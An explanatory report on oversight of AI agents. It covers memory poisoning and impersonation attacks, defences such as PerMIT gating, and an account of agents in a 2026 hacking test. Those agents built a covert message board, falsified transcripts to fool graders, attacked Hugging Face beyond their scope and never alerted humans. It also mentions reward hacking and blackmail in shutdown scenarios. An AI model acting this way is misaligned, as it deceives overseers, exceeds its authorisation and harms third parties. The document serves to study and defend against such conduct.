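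The agents were right that nobody had stolen the account. But a thief would have sent the same reply, so the reply gave them no information. If Doug had put the chance of a stolen account at 10% before asking, it should have stayed at 10% afterwards. Mira's agreement added no evidence either, because it was based on the same reply.

They also rejected every other proof the sender offered, which is sensible when dealing with an impostor. But if the warning had been true, Andy could not have convinced them of it.

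These cases show what can happen but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues did not repeat each test systematically or record every failed attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents' software was also unreliable during the study, so some of the failures may be easy to fix.

### Moving warnings out of the text

The most direct way to stop agents from dropping a warning when they summarise is to keep it out of the text they summarise. When Firm A's research agent finds the hidden instructions, it could mark the spreadsheet as untrusted in a separate field, which conventional software would copy at every handoff. If this worked perfectly for the first two handoffs and the coding agent still overlooked 10% of warnings, 90% of warnings would be effective instead of 73%.

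Ma and colleagues tested a similar idea with permissions. Their agents answered requests by passing questions to a specialist agent. In 70 of 90 runs, the specialist revealed information that the person asking had no right to see. It could have checked what the person was allowed to see, but it never did. Their repair agent then changed the software to send the person's permissions with each question. In 20 runs after the change, there were no leaks, and all 20 questions still got a response.

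That is encouraging, but the first figure comes from ten models and the second from only one. The original leak rate varied from 11% to 100% between models, so the choice of model matters. Even for the one model tested, 20 runs without a leak are consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%.

The repairs for the other four simulations eliminated the targeted failure, but with the repair for the discount simulation, the final email was still wrong in 3 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 36%, so the repair may not have helped at all. It is easier to record a permission in a fixed field, such as "untrusted", than the meaning of a conversation, such as "the finance manager seemed to like the idea".

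A field also can't ensure that the coding agent follows the warning. For a serious warning, Firm A could have its software refuse to open a marked file until a person approves. It could also send the warning both directly to the coding agent and through the orchestrator. If the direct message gets through 90% of the time and fails independently of the chain, about 97% of warnings would arrive by at least one route.

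### Recording where a claim came from

If the coding agent reads only that "there may be some issues with the spreadsheet", it can't tell whether the warning came from a careful check or a guess. A source record would include which agent raised the concern, what it saw and when, and a hash of the file so that readers can confirm which version the agent meant. The record would also help an agent notice when three warnings come from one observation. A hash of the rules in Ash's memory would have shown that somebody had edited them.

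Agents are better at giving sources when the format requires it. In a test by Ma and colleagues, an AI auditor looked for failures in 100 records. When it had to fill in a structured report with references to particular steps, 80 of its 81 findings had references that led to real steps, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote in free text.

An agent can cite a real message and still misread it. The structured format also didn't make up for a weak auditor. With the same report, Grok 4.20 Reasoning found only 18 of 44 planted failures, while the original auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found all 44.

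Workers also need to know about the orchestrator if it edits what they read. Fukui suggests a "transparency mode" that shows the orchestrator's reasoning to workers and users. The experiment didn't show that hidden editing made the work worse, but the suggestion is still sensible because a worker can hardly question an edit it doesn't know about.

### Signed identities

Ash probably would not have been fooled by the impostor in a new channel if it had checked a stable identifier. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. They add that this is harder for agents that work across several platforms, where a reliable identifier may not exist. Signed agent cards partly solve the problem of identifying agents, but Ash needed to identify a person.

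A signature would not have shown whether Andy's account was stolen if the thief could have stolen the signing key too. Doug and Mira needed a check that didn't depend on the account, such as a call to a number Andy had registered earlier. Suppose the real Andy always passes that check and a thief passes it 5% of the time. A successful check would then reduce a 10% chance that the account was stolen to about 0.6%.

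### Review before an entry reaches shared memory

Firm A could also check entries before other agents see them. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that treats everything an agent gets from websites, files and tools as untrusted until it is approved. The main agent can read only a label for each untrusted entry in memory, while a second agent with no access to tools searches the contents. To use an entry, the main agent has to request approval from a person or another language model, which decides after seeing the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction.

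Jiang and colleagues proved that an entry from untrusted memory can reach a sensitive tool only if someone has approved that exact text for that tool. They also proved that hidden entries can't influence the main agent except through what the gate displays. A proof assistant confirmed the core of both results. The proofs assume that the display is accurate and that whoever approves an entry is entitled to do so, but not that the approval is wise.

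The team tested the system on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant harmful text in an agent's memory for use in a later session. Without a defence, up to 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the type of memory. With PerMIT and a language model as the gate, none succeeded against the four models tested. Even a gate that approved everything kept the success rate to 10% or less, so some of the protection comes from restricting how the agent uses memory.

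PerMIT's effect on ordinary work was mixed. On a score combining seven memory skills, GPT-5.4 fell from 99% with undefended search-based memory to 79% with PerMIT when it reviewed its own entries, while Kimi-K2.5 rose from 54% to 89%. PerMIT also searches memory differently, so the gate alone doesn't explain these changes.

Jiang and colleagues extend the gate to groups of users. Once enough members have approved an entry for a particular use, later users can rely on it without reviewing it again. Suppose an entry needs ten approvals, an attacker controls three members, and each honest reviewer spots a harmful entry 70% of the time. The other seven reviewers will all miss a harmful entry about 0.02% of the time (0.3⁷) if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

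Correlated mistakes also raised the risk in the team's own simulations. Yet in its test with up to 90 agents handling telecom support, a single model family wrote and reviewed the entries. None of the 12 planted attacks won community approval, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%. The team also hasn't tested attackers who keep rewriting an entry until it gets past a real reviewer.

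The shared notes raised average scores on new telecom tasks by about 0.14 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.11 for Kimi-K2.5, although GLM-5 showed no clear gain. But Jiang and colleagues state that trust in their system means "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness", and that approved memory may still contain inaccurate or invented claims. If an honest agent mistakenly noted that the spreadsheet was safe, the note could pass every check on its source and still mislead the coding agent.

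The group version also keeps warnings attached to the entries they concern. If a member rejects an entry, and the rejection meets certain conditions, the system flags the entry, suspends its progress towards community approval and asks later users for verdicts. In the telecom test, 12 rejections from a panel of 31 would remove an entry and 20 approvals would clear it. Until the panel reaches either threshold, anyone who retrieves the entry sees the flag and can use the entry only after approving it personally. Requiring multiple rejections prevents one mistaken or malicious member from deleting good information, but a harmful entry can stay available while the system collects verdicts.

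## What overseers learn from agents

Suppose Firm A's coding agent reports, "I fixed the bug and all tests pass." Its written reasoning includes the line, "I can't find the bug, so I'll delete the failing test." Its action record shows that it deleted one file and then ran the remaining tests. An overseer who reads only the report will approve the work, and one who reads only the action record may mistake the deletion for tidying up. The reasoning explains the deletion, provided the agent wrote down its real reason.

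### The agent's own report

A report is the quickest of the three to read, and it can mention assumptions and skipped steps that would take hours to find in a log. But developers often train agents on tasks where a grader rewards apparent success, and this can reward reports that hide failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026 that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. The incidents show that this happens at several major developers, but not how often, because nobody knows how many honest reports the same agents wrote.

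Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, tried to remove the incentive to hide failures. After GPT-5 Thinking had answered, they asked it for a confession, a second text stating whether the answer complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating did not reduce the model's reward. In tests for made-up facts, ignored instructions, scheming and cheating for reward, the model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed.

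Training improved this honesty only modestly. The method also assumes that admitting a fault is easier for the model than inventing a consistent lie, which is most plausible for blatant misconduct. It also can't reveal mistakes the model hasn't detected.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg et al., 2026) studied how agents account for a shared result. The study paired 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B in a game where searching further out for food brought a larger reward and a greater risk of meeting a predator. Each agent chose a location, the pair went to the midpoint between their choices, and each agent then divided the credit or blame for the result between itself and its partner.

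Like the people who had played the same game, the agents moved towards their partners' choices and claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who cared more about their partner's outcome showed less of this bias (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation was weaker among agents (−0.15) and disappeared once the team controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents' accounts of responsibility were "largely decoupled" from how they compromised, and caution against relying on such accounts for oversight.

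The accounts did partly reflect what the agents had done, since an agent that took more risk than its partner accepted more of the responsibility, much as people did. The study used a single model and never asked an agent to admit misconduct, so it doesn't show how often agents lie about breaking rules. It is still a good reason not to predict an agent's future behaviour from its description of its own role.

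### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. An overseer who reads it can see a plan before the agent carries it out and tell deliberate cheating from an honest mistake.

However, a model can be influenced by something it never writes down. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured this by adding hints about the answer to questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checking whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and leaving out a hint takes no effort. An agent planning a break-in over several days has much more to work out, so it would probably find it harder to keep the plan out of its reasoning.

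In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, found that agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. One agent wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

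Wijk and colleagues suspect that this has to do with OpenAI's practice of trying not to train models on their reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI heavily penalised a model during training for writing about cheating in its reasoning, and it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. A developer that wants honest reasoning therefore has to read it without punishing the model for what it reveals, which is hard when the content is alarming.

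Before July 2026, OpenAI used monitors that read agents' reasoning mainly on its staff's coding agents, and largely left out research work. It has since extended them to training and testing. According to OpenAI, the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what this incident looked like, and a monitor may do worse on misconduct that nobody has seen before.

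### The record of actions

An action log lists the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and the results it got back. It contains events that the agent left out of both its report and its reasoning, but it rarely shows why they happened. The log is trustworthy only if the agent can't alter it.

The agents in the July incident thought that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks honestly, although OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. They therefore looked for ways to make the transcripts misleading. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues stressed in a shorter summary that the falsifications they found were all easy-to-notice tests like this one.

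The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases that the investigators knew about from elsewhere, and a skilful forgery might leave no trace. However, OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. The two reports may refer to different logs. The investigators did not address the difference because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

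Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. To estimate how much, the investigators took 100 random messages between agents and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages, and for six more they identified the agent that was probably responsible. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. That is enough to reconstruct the main events, but a rare and important act, such as one agent trying to warn somebody, could be missing.

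### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test of hacking skill described earlier, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the test's scorer worked in order to trick it.

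The investigators can't say how many of the 700 recognised that the attack was out of bounds, because they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. In those, agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

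Agents' objections sometimes worked, but only among the agents themselves. One agent declined to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. A second held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", in the investigators' paraphrase, but continued with the attack. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering.

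No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found 10 possible cases of an agent considering it, of which three to six were real. One agent thought that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Others saw no way to alert anyone, and one noted, "We can notify? No user." None of them looked for a way. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

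People at OpenAI had nevertheless seen parts of the problem weeks before, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's own report both describe:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes during training and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both |
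| 27 June | Probed the internal network during ExploitGym | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded an internal software service | Another alert led staff to signs of a break-in, and they rebuilt and repaired the service |
| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests |
| 10–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
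| 17 July | – | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A further alert led staff to investigate and stop the test |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, the responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using an improvised message board. But when the service failed in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI fixed the software fault and blocked the access the agents had gained, but the agents still had the same tendencies and many of the same impossible tasks. They were communicating again about a day after the tests resumed.

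A week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI worked out what had happened, with the victim's help. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials when responding to the attack, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The overlap was convincing because neither company's agents or staff could have edited the other's records to match.

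### What the investigators had to take on trust

Some transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case, its description of a disguised attempt to insert malicious code did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. They noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught one.

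This matters most for the findings that something was absent or rare. For example, the investigators found little reasoning about deceiving humans, but they relied on the model to find it. An early search for deception missed the falsified results, which were discovered only on the third visit. A second search with another company's model would have helped, although models from different companies share some errors.

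They also couldn't question the main model involved, an internal research model to which OpenAI had cut off access. OpenAI let them publish 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and required them to paraphrase the rest. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data. Without that access, investigators can describe what the agents did in July but can't test whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

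### Records out of the agent's reach

Hashes and public logs don't help if the agent falsifies a result before the software records it, because the hash will then match the false version. Firm A should therefore run its recording software on a separate machine that the agent can't control, and compare that record with one from another source, such as the network equipment.

The two sources also need separate passwords, because an overseer can't rely on a second record if the same break-in exposes both. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

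Complete records are expensive to read. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits on some 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each. Examining tens of thousands of runs this way would cost millions, so a developer needs cheaper monitors for routine work and can save close examination for the runs those monitors flag.

### A route for agents to raise concerns

If Firm A wants its agents to report problems, it has to give them somewhere to send reports and tell them that reporting is part of the task. A simple tool that sends a message to the firm's safety staff would do. The tool should work even when the agent has no user to talk to. Firm A should also make sure that a report can't lower the agent's score, for the same reason that OpenAI separated the reward for a confession from the reward for the answer.

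One report might have been enough in July. The 700 attackers ran on two models and encouraged one another, so they may well all have stayed silent for the same reasons. If each had independently had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would have been 99.9%. The agent that dismissed reporting as somebody else's task would probably have ignored a reporting tool too. Firm A would have to test whether its agents use the tool, for example by leaving a fake stolen password where they will find it.

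The reporting route should also cover broken tasks. The message board began with an agent asking for ideas about a task it had correctly judged impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If agents could have reported a task as broken and stopped, staff might have had a useful list of faults before the attack. Some agents would give up on tasks that are merely hard, but staff could check whether any other agent had solved them.

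Agents' reports will sometimes be false. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a murder witness for the Philadelphia police, and the agent Ash spread an impostor's warning to its whole contact list. Attackers could also plant text to provoke false reports. The tool should therefore send reports only to Firm A's staff, who can check a report against the action record before warning anyone outside the firm.

### Someone who has to answer

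The alert on 27 June arrived and staff investigated it, so better monitors would not necessarily have changed the decision. OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Responders had confirmed that the activity in June was real, so under this rule the test should have stopped if the alert counted as serious. OpenAI is also clarifying who may pause a test and who may restart it.

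The rule causes problems if most alerts are false. Suppose Firm A runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and 10 involve serious misconduct. A monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,990 tasks will produce about 1,009 alerts a day, of which about one in 112 is real. At 10 minutes per alert, checking them would take 21 people working eight hours each. The reviewers would soon assume that the next alert is false, and a rule that makes them pause whenever they are unsure would stop a lot of harmless work.

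A stricter setting might catch only five of the 10 but wrongly flag just 0.01% of the rest. That makes about 15 alerts a day, a third of them real, which one person could check in two and a half hours. Firm A would miss more agents that misbehave alone. The stricter setting would matter much less for a large group, because a monitor that misses half the agents still has hundreds of chances to detect one, unless they all behave in a way it doesn't recognise. The firm can also combine alerts that involve the same files or machines, so 700 agents on one message board become one urgent case instead of 700.

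Someone still has to respond to an alert. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't reply within a short time, which applies the idea of pausing on silence to a company's own staff. It also plans automated checks of whether its detection tools work. Firm A could test its staff's response as well by staging a fake incident and timing how long someone takes to stop the test.

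## Sharing between developers

Suppose Firm A's staff confirm that their agents break into other companies' servers when a test is too hard. Firm B's agents may do this too, because they are trained in much the same way, but Firm B can't read Firm A's logs. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet without permission. A rival that heard about this at the time could have checked its own agents about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

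### The Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange some kinds of safety information. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. As of May 2026, the participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was not on the list, nor was any Chinese developer.

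The agreement covers three categories of information:

| Category | The Forum's examples | What Firm A might send |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), poisoned training data | A prompt that makes its model help with network intrusions |
| Threats | Possible attackers, methods of attack, technical signs of an attack | Network addresses used by a group trying to steal its weights |
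| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking skill, autonomy | The finding that its new model can break into well-defended networks |

A warning about Firm A's misbehaving agents doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The second is about people who attack models. "Autonomy" in the third might cover such a warning, but a tendency to cheat is different from an ability to act alone. The Forum drew up the categories before the incidents of 2026, and they seem better suited to misuse than to agents that exceed their instructions.

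Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including evaluations, safeguards, monitoring, safety research and incident response planning. If Firm A sends Firm B a jailbreak, B can add it to a benchmark or use it to generate training data that teaches B's model to resist it. But B may not use a description of A's new capability to plan a competing product. This restriction is hard to enforce, because B's engineers can't forget that the capability is achievable.

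The Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the scope narrow. It wants the exchange to connect the teams building defences against particular risks, and it expects companies to stay involved if most of what they receive is useful. With a vague mandate, it argues, members could swamp each other with trivial messages while an important one reaches nobody because no one is responsible for receiving it. A narrow scope also makes it easier to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

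Sharing could make each company much more likely to learn of a flaw. Suppose each of six companies has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw this month, independently of the others. There is a 74% chance that at least one of them finds it and can tell the rest. The benefit shrinks if all six use similar tests, since they will tend to miss the same flaws.

### What outsiders can check

After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that this supported members' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or hacking that could have a harmless or a dangerous purpose.

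These claims are plausible. Even before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports. But the update doesn't include the number of messages, an example of a flaw that one company fixed after another's warning, or how long warnings took to arrive. The Forum hasn't published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether a member must share anything or what happens if it misuses a rival's information.

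A member that shares nothing may have found nothing or may be withholding its findings. The same ambiguity protects silent developers in Dye's model. Other members may notice if one company receives much more information than it shares, but the public can't.

The Forum could answer some of these questions without revealing secrets by publishing how many warnings it passed on in each category, the typical time between discovery and delivery, and the share that led a recipient to change something. These figures would still need to be used carefully, because rewarding companies for sending more warnings would encourage trivial ones.

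The Forum plans to build channels to governments and invite other frontier developers to take part. Wider membership would help most with flaws that affect everyone, but each new member adds another way for a warning to leak.

### Testing each other's models

Companies can also test a rival's models for problems directly. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and July 2025, and each published its results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models and accessed the other company's models through an API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

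OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3 did. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements.

Which behaviour looks better depends on the scoring. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong, while a second declines 10 and gets 45 of the other 90 wrong. Both are wrong half the time when they answer. The second makes three times as many false statements, but the first is useless for 70 of the questions.

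Anthropic found that o3 generally behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. Models from both companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in artificial scenarios where an operator was about to shut them down.

Both companies published findings that favoured a competitor. This makes the reports more believable, since a company that wanted only to embarrass its rival would have left those findings out. Another company's tests are also less likely to have the same blind spots as the developer's in-house tests.

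The comparisons between companies are less reliable. A developer may already have fixed the faults that its own tests detect, which gives its models an advantage on those tests. The scenarios were artificial, and a model that recognised them as tests might have behaved differently. The results were also soon out of date, because OpenAI released GPT-5 before the reports came out. Most importantly, each company tested only models that the other already sold.

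Access also depended on goodwill. On 1 August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Safety evaluation is hard to separate from competitive use, because a developer can also use a list of a rival's weaknesses to sell its own products.

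### The contract discussed in 2026

In September 2026 a news story revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with their lawyers earlier that year on a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

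Accounts differ on what became of the proposed deal. The headline of the original story, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, reports only that the companies came close to an agreement. A day later, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as ongoing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, then wrote that the companies had "quietly killed" the deal after it reached the contract stage.

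*오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, gives the most careful account. It relays that a person familiar with the talks thought it unclear whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's hacking incidents. Both companies declined to comment. None of these accounts reports that the contract was signed, and the evidence that the deal collapsed is thin, so it is safest to treat the contract as negotiated but unconfirmed. SBS, Wallstreetcn and Rai all drew on The Information, so their agreement about the terms is not independent confirmation.

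Even a signed contract would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model involved was an internal research model, which the reported terms excluded. Musk has suggested that rival laboratories review each other's models before release. This broader arrangement would catch more, but it would reveal upcoming products to competitors, and a model can do damage inside a company long before anyone plans to release it. Sam Altman has instead backed independent evaluators inside each company, who can examine unreleased models without working for a rival.

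### A flaw in several companies' models

Now suppose a university researcher finds a prompt that makes Firm A's model help with network intrusions. She finds that it also works on models from Firms B, C and D. Firm D has released its model's weights for anyone to download, while the other three firms run their models on their own servers.

An outside researcher who finds the same flaw in four companies' models may have broken their terms of service by testing them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that outside researchers need legal protection when they look for flaws in good faith, since the fear of a lawsuit or a suspended account can stop them from reporting what they find. They also propose a standard report form, rules for researchers, and programmes at each developer for receiving reports about a wide range of flaws. With a standard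 form, the researcher could describe the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the problem once, instead of filling in four different forms.

She still has to find the right person at each company. For ordinary software, she could ask the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the affected companies and normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if some of them haven't fixed it. Longpre and colleagues want a similar centre to pass reports about AI flaws to everyone affected.

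Without a coordinator, the warning may reach only the first company the researcher contacts. If that is Firm A, Firm A can alert Firm B through the Forum if both are members. Firm C is outside the Forum, so somebody has to write to it separately. Firm A might not do so, either because it doesn't know that Firm C's model has the flaw or because it feels no urgency about helping a competitor.

The researcher and the companies also need an embargo, a period during which they keep private the exact prompt and anything else that would let an attacker reconstruct it. Suppose Firm A can block the prompt in five days, Firm B in 10 and Firm C in 30. If Firm A announces its fix on day five, attackers may work out the prompt and use it on Firm C's model for 25 days. Waiting for Firm C protects its customers, but it also lets a slow company delay everyone else's announcement. A fixed deadline limits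 this delay, as long as the coordinator can bring it forward if attackers start using the prompt.

No deadline will be late enough for Firm D, which can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Reaching downstream developers

Thousands of companies may have built products on these four models. Telling all of them about the prompt in advance would defeat the embargo. If each organisation that knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 4% with four developers. If 500 downstream developers also know, the chance is more than 99%.

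They could still receive a warning that doesn't include the prompt. Firm A might write, "Until 14 March, don't let our model open files from people outside your company." The recipient learns what to do, and an attacker learns much less than from the prompt itself. How well such a warning travels depends on how the recipient gets its model:

| Who needs the warning | How it could arrive | How it could fail |
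|---|---|---|
| A company using Firm A's latest model through an API | Firm A fixes the model and emails its customers | Firm A fixes the model silently, and the company never checks for earlier damage |
| A company that has stayed on an older version | A notice about that version | Firm A fixes only the latest one |
| A company that bought a product containing the model | A message from the product's seller | The seller doesn't pass it on |
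| A company that downloaded Firm D's weights | A public announcement | Nobody has a list of everyone who has a copy |

The first case is easy to overlook because the repair arrives automatically. Suppose a hospital's software used Firm A's model to sort incoming messages, and somebody exploited the flaw a week before the fix. If Firm A fixes the flaw without telling the hospital, the hospital is protected only from later attacks. To search its records for the earlier one, it has to know the dates and the kind of attack.

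Members of the Forum may also be unsure whether they can pass on a rival's warning. The nine permitted uses cover a company's own models, systems and policies, along with safety research and guidance, but none expressly includes alerting customers. The agreement itself may be more specific. If it isn't, Firm B might use Firm A's warning to protect its own model without telling its downstream developers.

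The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to give downstream developers up-to-date documentation on what the models can and can't do. Most free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The documentation helps developers choose a model and build on it safely, but it is a poor way to deliver an urgent warning because few developers check it every day.

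Industries that use AI already have bodies that could pass on developers' warnings. Health-ISAC, for example, circulates security warnings among health organisations. Its president, Denise Anderson, supports a proposed US law on sharing between AI developers because she expects warnings to protect hospitals and patients too. An AI developer could send one warning to a body like this instead of trying to find every hospital that uses its model, though the body would need to know which members use it.

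### Threat data and the pace of development

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit competition, for instance by fixing prices or holding back products. The most useful safety messages between developers sometimes look like the start of such an agreement.

The main precedent is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on sharing information about cyber threats. It covers technical material, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, which it distinguishes from sensitive business information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategy. According to Mondaq, the statement is a useful model for exchanging AI vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defences, but less useful for discussions of capabilities, investment or release dates.

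By that reasoning, Firm A's messages to Firm B range from fairly safe to risky:

| Firm A's message to Firm B | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| "This prompt gets past our safeguards, and this filter blocks it" | Low |
| "Our unreleased model can break into well-defended networks" | Uncertain, because it reveals a capability |
| "We plan to release the model in March" | Higher, because it reveals a business plan |
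| "Let's both wait until June" | Highest, because it proposes a joint limit on output |

The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, includes messages about a rival's capability. The Forum's legal procedures and restrictions on use should help, but these messages still differ from ordinary threat data.

In the original problem, each of the two firms would pause only if it was at least 80% confident that the other would too. Exchanging threat data can convince both that the danger is real, but neither learns from it what the other will do. Each firm may lawfully decide to slow down by itself, as Mondaq notes, but the promise that would make a joint pause work has the most uncertain legal status.

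Developers disagree about whether they need new legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He compared the work to airlines helping one another with safety, NDTV Profit reported. Dario Amodei wants a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on slowing down. The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant only shared tests and warnings.

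Officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep out challengers. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing law already allows for cooperation on safety and invited laboratories to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held Woodward's role, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

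Ferguson's worry applies most to joint delays and shared technical standards, which large companies could design to suit themselves. It also applies slightly to threat data. If only six companies exchange warnings, a new competitor has to discover jailbreaks by itself. The Forum's plan to admit other developers would therefore make the exchange fairer and more useful.

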